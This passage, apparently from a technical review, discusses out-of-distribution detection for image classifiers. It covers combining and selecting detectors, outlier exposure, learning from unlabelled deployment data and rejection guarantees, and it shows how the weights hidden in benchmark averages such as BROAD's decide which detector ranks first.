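The ensemble beats the best single detector on only two kinds of shift, both times by less than a point. But it is never far behind on the others, so its average is 6.86 points above the highest average of any single detector. A user who knew which kind of shift to expect and picked the best single detector for it would average only 1.4 points more than the ensemble.

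The gain is smaller on the ResNet-50, for which Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose a slightly different set of eight scores. The ensemble averages 73.87%, which is 1.94 points above the best single detector, SHE, at 71.93%. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. The 4.04-point improvement they report is relative to ReAct. On images with several labels, the ensemble is 6.7 points below MSP.

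Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that a generative model avoids the bias of scores designed for particular shifts, because it learns the whole distribution of its inputs. However, flagging low-density inputs also relies on an assumption about the shift, and density depends on the coordinates, which here are the scores. Replacing MSP with its logarithm would leave MSP's own AUROC unchanged, but could change which pictures the ensemble flags. Choosing scores by how well they identify mistakes on ID pictures adds the assumption that the same scores will identify shifts.

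Computing many scores is also slow. On the ResNet-50, the eight scores chosen for the vision transformer take up to 13.92 times as long as an ordinary run of the network. A faster ensemble of five scores adds 19–25% to the running time and averages 82.65% on the vision transformer and 72.27% on the ResNet-50.

A simpler combination does not reliably help. Li and colleagues added the normalized MSP and Mahalanobis scores together. The sum detected textures better for some networks, but had no clear advantage over the individual scores on nature photographs or new classes. No combination can separate pictures that the network represents with the same features.

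### Combining p-values

Scores have different units and distributions, so a plain average can give too much weight to whichever score has the largest range. *Combine and Conquer* avoids this by converting each score into a p-value, the share of held-out ID inputs that look at least as suspicious. A p-value of 0.03 means that only 3% of ID inputs have a score as suspicious as this one. Fisher's method, which dates from 1925, then combines the k p-values into one statistic:

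F(x) = −2 [ln p₁(x) + … + ln pₖ(x)].

If the p-values are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom on ID data, which gives a combined p-value. For two detectors, the combined p-value is u(1 − ln u), where u is the product of their p-values. The combined detector flags an input when this value is below 0.05, and the table shows three examples.

| The two p-values | F | Combined p-value | Flag? |
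|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.08 | 10.7 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.001 and 0.9 | 14.0 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.04 and 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.098 | No |

In the first row, neither detector would flag the input alone, but together they do. In the second, one very suspicious score outweighs an ordinary one. But in the third, combining the detectors misses an input that one of them would have flagged alone, because the other gives it a neutral score.

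Different detectors' scores for the same picture are not independent, because many detectors use the same logits. In the extreme case of two identical detectors, Fisher's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate gives 9.3%. With 14 identical detectors, it gives 23%. *Combine and Conquer* therefore uses Brown's 1975 correction, which replaces the chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one that has the same mean and variance as F on ID data. For two identical detectors, this restores the false-alarm rate to exactly 5%.

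The correction changes the threshold but not how F ranks inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. It also doesn't stop similar detectors from dominating the result. If ten of the 14 scores measure confidence in slightly different ways, F mostly measures confidence. The choice of detectors therefore acts as an unstated prior over which shifts will occur.

*Combine and Conquer* tests Fisher's method with 14 detectors on a ResNet-50, using ImageNet-1K and eight OOD collections, mostly of new classes. The method has an average AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector, MaxCos, which uses the angles between an image's features and the directions that represent the classes. It beats all 14 detectors on four of the eight collections, and it beats seven of the detectors, including MSP and energy, on every collection. On photographs of places, however, its AUROC is 93.1%, lower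 than ReAct's 95.8%.

Averaging standardized scores gives 89.3%, so most of the improvement comes from combining scores at all. Choosing which detectors to include can matter more. The best subset of four averages 91.4%, but finding it required labelled OOD pictures. The best four for a hard collection of new classes are MSP, GradNorm, ReAct and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. None of these is among the best four for an easy collection, which are DICE, MaxCos, ViM and a score that compares class probabilities with typical ones. *Combine and Conquer* acknowledges that no detector or combination method is best in every situation.

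### Selecting a detector from past results

Instead of combining all the detectors, a user could choose one that worked on similar data. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MetaOOD*, automate this choice for 11 detectors. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure each detector's AUROC on past pairs of ID and OOD datasets, where the correct answers are known.
2. Use a language model to turn short written descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers.
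3. Train a predictor that estimates a detector's performance from these numbers.
4. Describe the new pair of datasets in the same way, and choose the detector with the highest predicted performance.

On 24 new pairs, the selector had a better average rank than 11 alternatives, which included using MSP every time, choosing at random and averaging all the detectors' scores. Its advantage over always using the detector with the best past average was less certain, because the p-value of 0.018 would not be significant after a strict correction for 11 comparisons. Another alternative was to ask a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose from the descriptions alone. It chose the same detector, OpenMax, every time and still ranked among the top three approaches.

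The selector gets its information about the shift from the past results and the description of the new test data. Because the description covers the OOD pictures too, the user has to know roughly what they will be. The premise that the detector is fixed before Q therefore no longer holds, but a user who expects unknown animals and instead gets images from a faulty scanner will have a detector chosen for the animals. Qin and colleagues note that the method may work less well when past datasets are scarce or unlike the new one, and suggest that a future version could return "I do not know". *M3OOD* (2025) applies the same approach to data that combine several types of input.

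### Measuring reliability on labelled examples

*SABRE*, from August 2026, shows how badly past results can mislead. It applies nine detectors to CLIP, first with everyday photographs and then with microscope images of colorectal tissue. In the tissue test, five tissue types are in-distribution and three are out-of-distribution. The table shows AUROCs for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Nature photographs | Tissue |
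|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| MCM | 97.7% | 31.2% |
| MSP | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% |

The three scores based on confidence or class names are inverted on tissue, with AUROCs below 50%. Averaging one of them with a sound detector can cancel the signal. If one detector rates OOD pictures one standard deviation higher than ID pictures, and another rates them one standard deviation lower, averaging their scores gives both groups the same mean.

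*SABRE* describes a system in which a language model chooses up to three detectors for each picture. When the detectors are weighted equally, the system has an AUROC of 47.4% on tissue, slightly worse than guessing. The full system first measures each detector's AUROC, A, on labelled pictures from the place where the system will be used, then gives the detector a weight of max(0, 2A − 1). A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets zero.

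| Rule for the tissue images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model chooses up to three detectors, equal weights | 47.4% |
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 68.6% |
| Language model chooses, measured weights | 76.3% |
| Random choice, measured weights | 76.6% |
| All nine detectors, measured weights | 78.7% |
| Best single detector | 79.9% |

The weights account for nearly all of the recovery, since choosing detectors at random works as well as using the language model once the weights are in place. Running an average of 2.6 detectors per picture instead of nine mainly saves computing time. The weighting also discards some information, because the formula gives zero weight to a detector with an AUROC of 30%, even though reversing its scores would raise that to 70%.

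The system gets its information about the shift from 150 labelled pictures, half of them OOD, although 50 were enough in one test. These pictures are a sample from Q, so the system's success does not conflict with the proof. Weights measured on unfamiliar tissue may be wrong for a new kind of shift, such as a badly focused microscope. Weights also can't help when every detector is weak. On tissue images from an unrelated source, the best single detector reached only 52.1% and the system 51.4%.

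### Training on outliers

Another way to supply information about Q is to train the classifier on examples of OOD inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use a large, varied collection of outliers that doesn't contain the OOD test data. For a classifier with class probabilities f_y(x), they minimize

E_P[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_R[−(1/K) Σⱼ log fⱼ(x)],

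where R is the distribution of the outliers, K is the number of classes and λ is 0.5 for images. The first term rewards correct labels on ID pictures. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier.

This training turns MSP into a likelihood-ratio detector for R. Consider a picture x whose label would be certain if it came from P. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, its MSP after training is

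(1 + λρ/K) / (1 + λρ), where ρ = r(x)/p(x).

With ten classes, the MSP is 100% when ρ is 0, falls to 55% when ρ is 2, and approaches 10% as ρ grows. Flagging inputs with low MSP is then the same as flagging inputs with a high ratio of r(x) to p(x), which is optimal if the real OOD inputs come from R. It also works for any other Q that produces mostly inputs with a high ratio.

A varied R can cover many shifts. Using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers raised the average AUROC of MSP from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The outliers do not have to resemble the test data. Training a house-number classifier with natural images as outliers made it better at detecting emojis.

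The method works less well when the outliers are poorly chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of ID pictures as outliers, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other OOD pictures. Using CIFAR-10 as outliers for CIFAR-100 hardly helped, which they attribute to CIFAR-10's lack of variety. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the most difficult anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise.

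*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares three sets of outliers, using Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unseen test data. Outliers generated to be close to the ID data helped most, ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures came next, and house numbers helped least. All three gave better results than using no outliers.

Li and colleagues found clearer failures. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unknown" class of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, outlier exposure improved detection on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance, because the training encourages uncertainty about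 unusual pictures.

Outlier exposure drops the premise that the designer has only ID data. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the outliers as a substitute for real OOD data that weakens the conditions for learnability set out by Fang and colleagues. But the detector is still fixed before the real Q appears, so Proposition 1 still applies. The detector's success depends on covering the Qs that resemble R in the relevant ways instead of trying to handle every Q.

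### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A system in use receives a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and nobody has to label them for the mixture to be informative. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, assume that the designer has one sample from P and another from this mixture, which later work on image classifiers calls "wild" data. If π is the OOD share, the likelihood ratio of the mixture to P is

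[(1 − π)p(x) + πq(x)] / p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x).

When π is above zero, this ratio rises with q(x)/p(x), so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. A classifier that learns to separate the mixture from the ID sample therefore learns the best detector for Q, even if the designer doesn't know Q or π.

In the camera example, suppose 10% of the pictures in use come from shift A or shift B. The table shows how often each group of pictures appears, with its ratio to P in brackets.

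| Group | Under P | In use, with shift A | In use, with shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 83% (0.92) | 83% (0.92) |
| Blurred | 5% | 12.5% (2.5) | 4.5% (0.9) |
| Unusual objects | 5% | 4.5% (0.9) | 12.5% (2.5) |

The same procedure flags blurred pictures under A and unusual objects under B, without needing weights for the two shifts. It avoids the limit, which assumes the detector is fixed before Q, by building the detector after Q. It can also learn to detect the Q from Proposition 1 that leaves an earlier detector's scores unchanged. In the example with four pictures, where that Q makes cats more common and trucks rarer, the learned detector raises the AUROC from 50% to 59%. No detector can do better on this Q, because Q produces the same four pictures as P.

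The method needs much more data when OOD inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an excess in the share of the mixture that the classifier misses can become 1/π times as large in the share of Q that it misses. If π is 1%, an excess of 0.1 percentage points can grow to 10 points. The statistical error in their guarantee falls roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so a tenfold drop in π requires about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

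If π is zero, the mixture contains no information about Q, and the classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial, uniformly distributed points to the mixture. If the mixture contains enough real OOD inputs, they outweigh the artificial points. Otherwise, the artificial points lead the classifier to flag inputs in low-density regions. Blanchard and colleagues note that any other distribution could replace the uniform one, so the designer is again choosing a prior over shifts when the data provide no information.

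The user can't be sure that π is zero. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for continuous data, no method can give a useful upper limit on π that holds for all distributions, although a lower limit is possible. A detector learned from last month's pictures also has no guarantee against a shift that first appears today.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for any Q, including inputs chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier. Its method can refuse to label an input (rejection), and it sees all the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. Both abilities are necessary. A classifier that cannot reject inputs must guess the labels of those unlike any in its training data. If the method did not see the test inputs first, an attacker could find one mistake that the system accepts and repeat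 it forever, like the earlier Q that consists only of unflagged mistakes.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with two labels and a fixed class of possible classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled ID examples.
2. Search for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
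3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search until no such classifier exists.

If an attacker includes a thousand copies of an input that h misclassifies, a classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but not on that input will disagree with h on a thousand test inputs. The algorithm can then reject the input, although it might have missed a single copy.

The proof assumes that the true labelling function belongs to the class and that h makes no mistakes on the training examples, so the true function agrees with h on all of them. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the test inputs without rejecting them, the true function would satisfy step 2, and the search would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new ID inputs if the class is not too complex.

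For a class with VC dimension d and n examples from each of P and Q, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It limits the rejection rate on P to ε* and the share of inputs from Q that the system accepts and mislabels to 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the limits are about 10% and 20%. With ten million examples, they fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit for them at these sample sizes.

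Rejectron drops two premises. It decides what to reject after the test inputs have been drawn from Q, and its guarantee concerns wrong labels rather than detection. If Q produces familiar pictures in new proportions, the system can accept all of them as long as it labels them correctly. Its rejection rate on Q can exceed its rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, so it rejects few inputs when the shift is small.

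The method suits inputs that can wait for a decision, or a daily review of decisions already made. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm, which does not use the training labels, on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. The algorithm had high accuracy on the letters it accepted and rejected mostly capitals.

The guarantee weakens if no classifier in the class is perfect. When the best one has an error rate of η on both P and Q, no algorithm can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than a multiple of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. The theorem also assumes that every test input has a correct label among the training classes, so it covers blur and attacks but not an animal outside those classes.

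## What an average score on a mixed benchmark measures

The case for BROAD's ensemble rests on its average over five kinds of shift, and any such average contains a prior over shifts. Suppose a benchmark pools k OOD datasets, with nⱼ pictures in dataset j and n in total, and compares them all with the same ID pictures. A random OOD picture comes from dataset j with probability nⱼ/n. If it does, the probability that it gets a more suspicious score than a random ID picture is the AUROC for dataset j. Hence

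pooled AUROC = (n₁/n) · AUROC₁ + … + (nₖ/n) · AUROCₖ.

The dataset sizes therefore act as the weights in the mixture formula above. In the first numerical example, the same detector had an AUROC of 92% on three OOD inputs from one shift and 33% on three from another. Pooling all six gives 62.5%, halfway between the two. With 30 inputs from the second shift and the same pattern of scores, the pooled AUROC would be 39%, even though the detector and the shifts would be the same.

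Some benchmarks pool their data. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) calculates the AUROC over several OOD collections combined, so larger collections count for more. Averaging the separate AUROCs is also a weighting choice, since it counts every collection equally.

The identity requires the tests to share a set of ID pictures. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, gives the formula for two groups of patients that each contain positive and negative cases. The overall AUROC then also depends on how positives from one group compare with negatives from the other. For example, suppose one test has ID scores of 1 and 2 and OOD scores of 3 and 4, and another has ID scores of 5 and 6 and OOD scores of 7 and 8. Each test has an AUROC of 100%, but pooling them gives 75%, because the first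 test's OOD scores are below the second test's ID scores. BROAD's tests don't all share an ID set, because its pictures with several labels have their own, so its weighted average of five AUROCs is not exactly the AUROC of any pooled dataset.

### Which other measures are weighted averages

A measure has the same property if it is an average over OOD inputs once the ID data are fixed. The detection rate at a fixed threshold is such an average, and so is FPR95, because its threshold depends only on the ID data. Other common measures are not averages of this kind.

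| Measure | Is the pooled value the size-weighted average? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Yes | It averages over OOD inputs |
| Detection rate at a fixed threshold, FPR95 | Yes | The threshold is the same for every dataset |
| Precision, AUPR | No | Adding OOD inputs changes the OOD share |
| Lowest detection error | No | Each dataset can have a different best threshold |
| Mean rank | No | Ranks depend on the other detectors in the comparison |

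Suppose a detector flags 10 of 100 ID pictures, all 100 pictures in one OOD dataset and 10 of 100 in another. Its precision is 100/110, or 91%, on the first dataset and 50% on the second. When the two OOD datasets are pooled, its precision is 110/120, or 92%, which is higher than on either dataset alone.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines detection error as the lowest average of the two error rates over all thresholds. Suppose half the ID inputs score 1 and half score 3, while one shift always produces a score of 2 and another always produces 4. The lowest error is 25% for the first shift and zero for the second, but the two need different thresholds. If the shifts are pooled equally and share one threshold, the lowest error is 25%. Averaging the separate errors gives 12.5%, but achieving that would require knowing which shift had occurred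 in order to choose the threshold.

Mean ranks discard the size of the differences between detectors, and they depend on the metric used to rank them. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ranks detectors on eight tasks. The maximum logit has a better mean rank than MSP by AUROC (10.0 against 11.3) but a worse one by FPR95 (10.4 against 9.1).

### Reweighting BROAD

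The vision-transformer results of Guille-Escuret and colleagues clearly show the effect of the weights. The table compares the all-layer Mahalanobis score with ViM.

| Kind of shift | Mahalanobis, all layers | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | 89.17% | 95.76% |
| Attacks | 85.64% | 56.85% |
| Synthetic images | 72.45% | 61.01% |
| Corruptions | 95.55% | 79.79% |
| Several labels | 26.06% | 68.45% |
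| Average with equal weights | **73.77%** | 72.37% |
| Average with 60% on new classes and 10% on each other kind | 81.47% | **84.07%** |

The Mahalanobis score has the better average when all five kinds of shift have equal weight, but ViM does better if most unexpected pictures show new classes. ViM moves ahead when new classes reach 34% of the weight and the other four kinds share the rest equally. Raising the weight of several labels from 20% to 23% would also put ViM ahead.

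The last-layer Mahalanobis score beats both detectors and ranks first of the 17 under both weightings, with averages of 77.56% and 87.47%. The next table shows how much one weight can change before another detector overtakes the Mahalanobis score, again with the remaining weight split equally.

| Weight that changes | Range in which the last-layer Mahalanobis score leads | Leader just below the range | Leader just above the range |
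|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 8% to 100% | DICE | – |
| Attacks | 11% to 41% | GradNorm | Mahalanobis, all layers |
| Synthetic images | 0% to 39% | – | GradNorm |
| Corruptions | 0% to 39% | – | Mahalanobis, all layers |
| Several labels | 11% to 31% | Mahalanobis, all layers | GradNorm |

This lead is fairly stable, but another natural choice of weights reverses it. BROAD averages first within each kind of shift and then across kinds, so the one dataset with several labels has a weight of 20%, while each of the four attack datasets has 5%. If all 14 datasets for this network had equal weight, the all-layer Mahalanobis score would come first with 83.1%, ahead of the last-layer version with 80.4%.

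Ranking detectors by their lowest score over the five kinds gives a third answer. GradNorm comes first with a minimum of 65.17%, on attacks, while the last-layer Mahalanobis score falls to 63.41% on several labels. But GradNorm's figure is an average over four attack datasets, and its AUROC on one of the white-box attacks is only 35%. If detectors are ranked by their lowest AUROC on any single dataset, SHE comes first with 57%. Using the minimum avoids having to weight the kinds, but someone still has to decide what counts as one kind.

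### Which pictures a detector should flag

Changing the weights in the average does not resolve disagreements about which images count as OOD. In BROAD, a blurred photograph of a known animal is OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count it as ID. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, count it as OOD only if the classifier mislabels it.

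| Picture | BROAD's main test | Full-spectrum detection | Averly and Chao |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Known class, altered, wrong label | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Known class, altered, correct label | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Known class, ordinary, wrong label | Accept | Accept | Flag |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues give practical reasons for their definition. Flagging an input can be easier than classifying it correctly. A failed attack may matter for security even though the classifier still gives the right label, and a user may want to identify synthetic images regardless of how the classifier labels them.

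Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that flagging every change in appearance contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. One of their benchmarks imitates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training images come from one source, and the shifted ID images come from other hospitals, where the system should still work. MSP has an AUROC of only 11% for CT scans, a different type of medical image, because it usually rates the other hospitals' X-rays as more suspicious than the CT scans.

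Their detector, SEM, divides the probability of a picture's high-level features by the probability of simple style statistics from the network's first layer. The division is meant to cancel out style, much as the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues cancels out the background. The table shows AUROCs for a classifier of handwritten digits. The full-spectrum test adds house numbers and digits from postal mail to the ID data.

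| Detector | Letters, usual test | Clothing, usual test | Letters, full-spectrum | Clothing, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 99.7% | 99.9% | 25.5% | 37.6% |
| SEM | 99.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 80.2% |

Energy does slightly better than SEM on the usual test and far worse on the full-spectrum test, although both use the same OOD pictures. The full-spectrum test adds 35,330 digits to the 10,000 ordinary ones. With the ID pictures pooled in these proportions, energy's full-spectrum AUROC of 25.5% on letters implies an AUROC of about 4.5% for letters against the added digits alone. A score that used only the style statistics reached 99.8% on letters and 99.9% on clothing in the usual test, so a detector can do well on that test without recognising new classes.

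SEM's advantage does not hold for every shift. In the X-ray benchmark, it reached 99.5% on CT scans but only 52.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the Mahalanobis score reached 77.1%. Accepting every altered picture can also be dangerous. Averly and Chao report that a standard ResNet-50 labels only 24% of sketches of ImageNet classes correctly, so a detector that accepted all the sketches would let through mostly wrong labels.

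Averly and Chao consider it ill-posed to require a detector to flag every altered picture or to accept every one. Flagging them all would be right if the classifier always mislabelled them, and accepting them all would be right if it never did. Their example is a large CLIP model that correctly labels 88% of the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures, MSP accepts 96% of the renditions. This is nearly perfect if the goal is to accept all the renditions, but if the goal is to flag them all, the detection rate is 4%, which is worse than flagging at random. Under Averly and Chao's definition, the detector should flag the 12% that the model gets wrong.

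Their definition also changes which detectors look good. On every network they tested, MSP was the best of five detectors at finding ImageNet pictures the network had mislabelled. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong labels on altered pictures, but no detector was clearly best for new classes.

BROAD's test of how well detectors find the classifier's mistakes shows a similar change. On the vision transformer, MSP averages 85.1% and the all-layer Mahalanobis score averages 81.2%, the reverse of their order in the main test. The Mahalanobis score is still better at finding mistakes on attacked and corrupted pictures. Its average is lower because it also includes mistakes on ordinary pictures, where the Mahalanobis score reaches 55% and MSP reaches 89%. If the other two categories are weighted equally, MSP has the higher average whenever mistakes on ordinary pictures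 get more than about 25% of the weight.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal with a real camera. The team displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them about 202,000 times, varying the room lighting and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. ViM was the best of five detectors on datasets of new classes. On the photographs, ViM and ASH were the worst under Averly and Chao's definition, and the older MSP did better. ViM often accepted photographs taken at settings where the classifier's accuracy was close to zero. Photographs of a screen may differ from photographs of real objects, but the changes came from a lens and sensor rather than software.

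Averly and Chao's definition suits a user who only wants to avoid wrong labels. However, a tester needs the correct label for every altered picture, and the pictures a detector should flag change whenever the classifier does. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) excludes comparisons between error detectors attached to different classifiers because the detectors would have different targets. The definition also gives no reason to flag a synthetic image or a failed attack that the classifier labels correctly.

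### A detector that takes the task into account

Kozyra and Reinert, in *TASTE*, build the classifier's behaviour into the score itself. Let f be a fixed output of the model, such as the probability of the predicted class, and let p be the density of the ID data. For each input, they calculate

Lf(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where ∇f describes how f changes when the input changes slightly, and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives. Under mild conditions, the average of Lf over ID data is zero. Over data from a shifted density q, the average is

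−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The second factor points in the direction where the shift makes inputs relatively more common. If the model's output does not change in that direction, the product is zero no matter how large the shift is.

For example, let P be the standard normal distribution in the plane and let f(x) = x₂ − x₁. Then Lf(x) = x₁ − x₂. Moving every point 10 units along the line x₁ = x₂ changes neither f nor the average of Lf, which stays at zero. Moving every point 10 units perpendicular to that line, towards larger x₁, raises the average to 14.1. Both shifts change the average log-density by the same amount. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task and found that the average of Lf was largest in magnitude in the directions where the network's errors were largest. On handwritten digits, moving a digit within the image changed neither the accuracy nor the score,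 while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the score.

A detector like this can do worse on a benchmark because it works as intended. One of the CIFAR-10 test sets in *TASTE* includes small translations, which are mostly harmless to the classifier, but the AUROC is computed as if every translated picture should be flagged. The sign of the detector's score also matters. In the example, moving the points the opposite way gives an average of −14.1, so ranking inputs by the signed value, as the CIFAR-10 tests do, would make that shift look unsuspicious.

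The headline result on ImageNet also depends on the weights. For ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert use an extended version that omits Δf and combines the responses of many classes. It has the highest overall AUROC, 79.9%, and the Mahalanobis score is second with 76.1%. That average covers ten sets of attacks and five ordinary OOD collections, so attacks have two-thirds of the weight. The extended version leads the Mahalanobis score on attacks, 77.4% to 67.9%, but trails it on the ordinary collections, 84.9% to 92.6%. The two would be level if attacks had 45% of the weight, and the Mahalanobis score would lead by 84.4% to 82.4% if attacks had one-third.

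Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that the method depends on an estimate of ∇log p and that they have no simple, practical way to check whether the estimate is accurate enough.

### How tuning puts the benchmark's weights into the detector

If a designer uses the benchmark to choose a detector's settings, the weights affect the detector itself as well as the final ranking. Choosing the settings with the highest average brings the detector's score closer to the likelihood ratio for the benchmark's own mixture of shifts. The benchmark's prior over shifts is then built into the detector, and the test result overstates how well the detector will do on any other mixture.

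This can happen indirectly, as when BROAD used ODIN's default settings, which came from tests on new classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on part of the near-OOD data, such as 1,000 of the letters. Researchers may also drop an idea after seeing poor benchmark results, which favors detectors that suit the benchmark even if nobody adjusts a setting.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) recommends setting the threshold on ID data, or on an OOD set not used in the final test, and using the same threshold for every OOD dataset. This keeps the test data from being used to set the threshold, but if the separate OOD set contains the same kinds of shift as the final test, the results don't show whether the detector works on a new kind.

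A stricter test is to choose the detector with the highest average on four kinds of shift and measure its AUROC on the fifth. The table shows the results for BROAD's 17 single detectors on the vision transformer, with a different kind held out in each row.

| Kind held out | Detector selected on the other four | Average on those four | AUROC on the held-out kind | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
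| New classes | DICE | 76.0% | 55.7% | 97.4% |
| Attacks | GradNorm | 79.4% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic images | Mahalanobis, last layer | 79.7% | 69.0% | 77.8% |
| Corruptions | Mahalanobis, last layer | 76.1% | 83.3% | 95.6% |
| Several labels | Mahalanobis, all layers | 85.7% | 26.1% | 72.5% |

The selected detectors average 79.4% on the kinds of shift used to select them and 59.8% on the held-out kinds, compared with an average of 70.1% for choosing one of the 17 at random. Part of this shortfall comes from the selection procedure, because among detectors with similar overall averages, the best on four kinds must be relatively poor on the fifth. Five kinds are also too few for a precise estimate. Even so, a high average on four kinds of shift was not evidence of good performance on the fifth in this test.

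Overlap between datasets is another source of leakage. De la Jara and colleagues found a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image in a collection that researchers use as far-OOD data for ImageNet. They also excluded an ID texture dataset from their averages because their OOD images included textures derived from it.

### How to report results

Separate results for each dataset, grouped by kind of shift, are the most useful thing a study can publish. Averly and Chao do something similar by reporting new classes, altered pictures and ordinary mistakes separately. When the datasets share an ID set, the AUROC and FPR95 of a mixture are weighted averages of the per-dataset values, so readers can calculate them for any mixture. They cannot do this from a single pooled figure or from AUPR.

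If a study also gives an average, it should state the weights and the reason for them, including how it groups the datasets. It should report the worst case too, because the two measures can rank detectors differently. In De la Jara and colleagues' tests on 17 ID datasets, the Mahalanobis score accepted the fewest OOD pictures on average, but NegLabel had the best worst case. The Mahalanobis score did worst on ImageNet, where it accepted 96% of OOD pictures.

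To test how sensitive a ranking is to the weights, it is enough to check the most extreme weights that a user considers reasonable, because the difference between two detectors' averages is linear in the weights. If every kind of shift in BROAD must have at least 10% of the weight, there are five extreme cases, each with 60% on one kind. The last-layer Mahalanobis score beats ViM in all five, and therefore for every weighting within these limits, although its lead falls to 0.1 points when images with several labels get 60% of the weight. To win for every possible weighting, a detector must beat its rivals on every kind of shift.

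This shortcut fails if the ID data change along with the OOD data, as they might when a hospital starts treating different patients. Each group of patients then affects both the ID and OOD data, and the result also depends on comparisons between groups. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* studies this case.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues give no error bars because they say their evaluations involve no randomness. But the test pictures are a sample. With 2,000 multi-label pictures, sampling alone can produce a standard error of up to one percentage point in an AUROC near 72%. The 0.6-point gap between D_α and MSP on that dataset is therefore hard to interpret without a test that compares the two on the same pictures. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses repeated cross-validation to test whether such differences are statistically significant.

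The larger uncertainty is whether another dataset of the same kind would give the same result, and more pictures from the same source would not remove it. For example, DICE's AUROC differed by 17 points between BROAD's two image generators.

Very easy datasets can make detectors look more alike than they are. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* reports CIFAR-10 results for eight detectors, which all have AUROCs of at least 99.96% on handwritten digits but range from 84.8% to 93.2% on CIFAR-100. Averaging the two scores roughly halves the differences between detectors and adds no information about which is better.

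A high AUROC may also reflect something other than the shift. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on agents in simulated environments by comparing the time steps before and after a disturbance. One detector had an AUROC of 81% even on runs without any disturbance, because its scores differed between earlier and later steps anyway. When the comparison matched the time steps, its overall AUROC on real disturbances was 54%. BROAD includes pictures with only one relevant class as a similar control.

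### Whether comparison needs a single number

A single score helps someone who has to install one detector, because they need to rank the candidates and a table with five columns may not do that. Announcing a fixed set of weights for the average before anyone sees the results also limits selective reporting. If each study could choose its own weights, it could put any of several BROAD detectors first, since four different ones lead when all the weight is on a single kind of shift.

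A benchmark has good reasons to report a default average, but the weights in that average are not necessarily right for a particular user. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which shifts will occur, though they depend on how the designers divided shifts into kinds. A hospital that will replace its scanner next month knows more about which shifts to expect, and can calculate its own average from the separate results.

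The hospital should also replace AUROC with the detection rate at the highest false-alarm rate it can tolerate, because AUROC includes performance at thresholds the hospital would never use. It first has to decide whether the detector should flag a correctly diagnosed X-ray from the new scanner.
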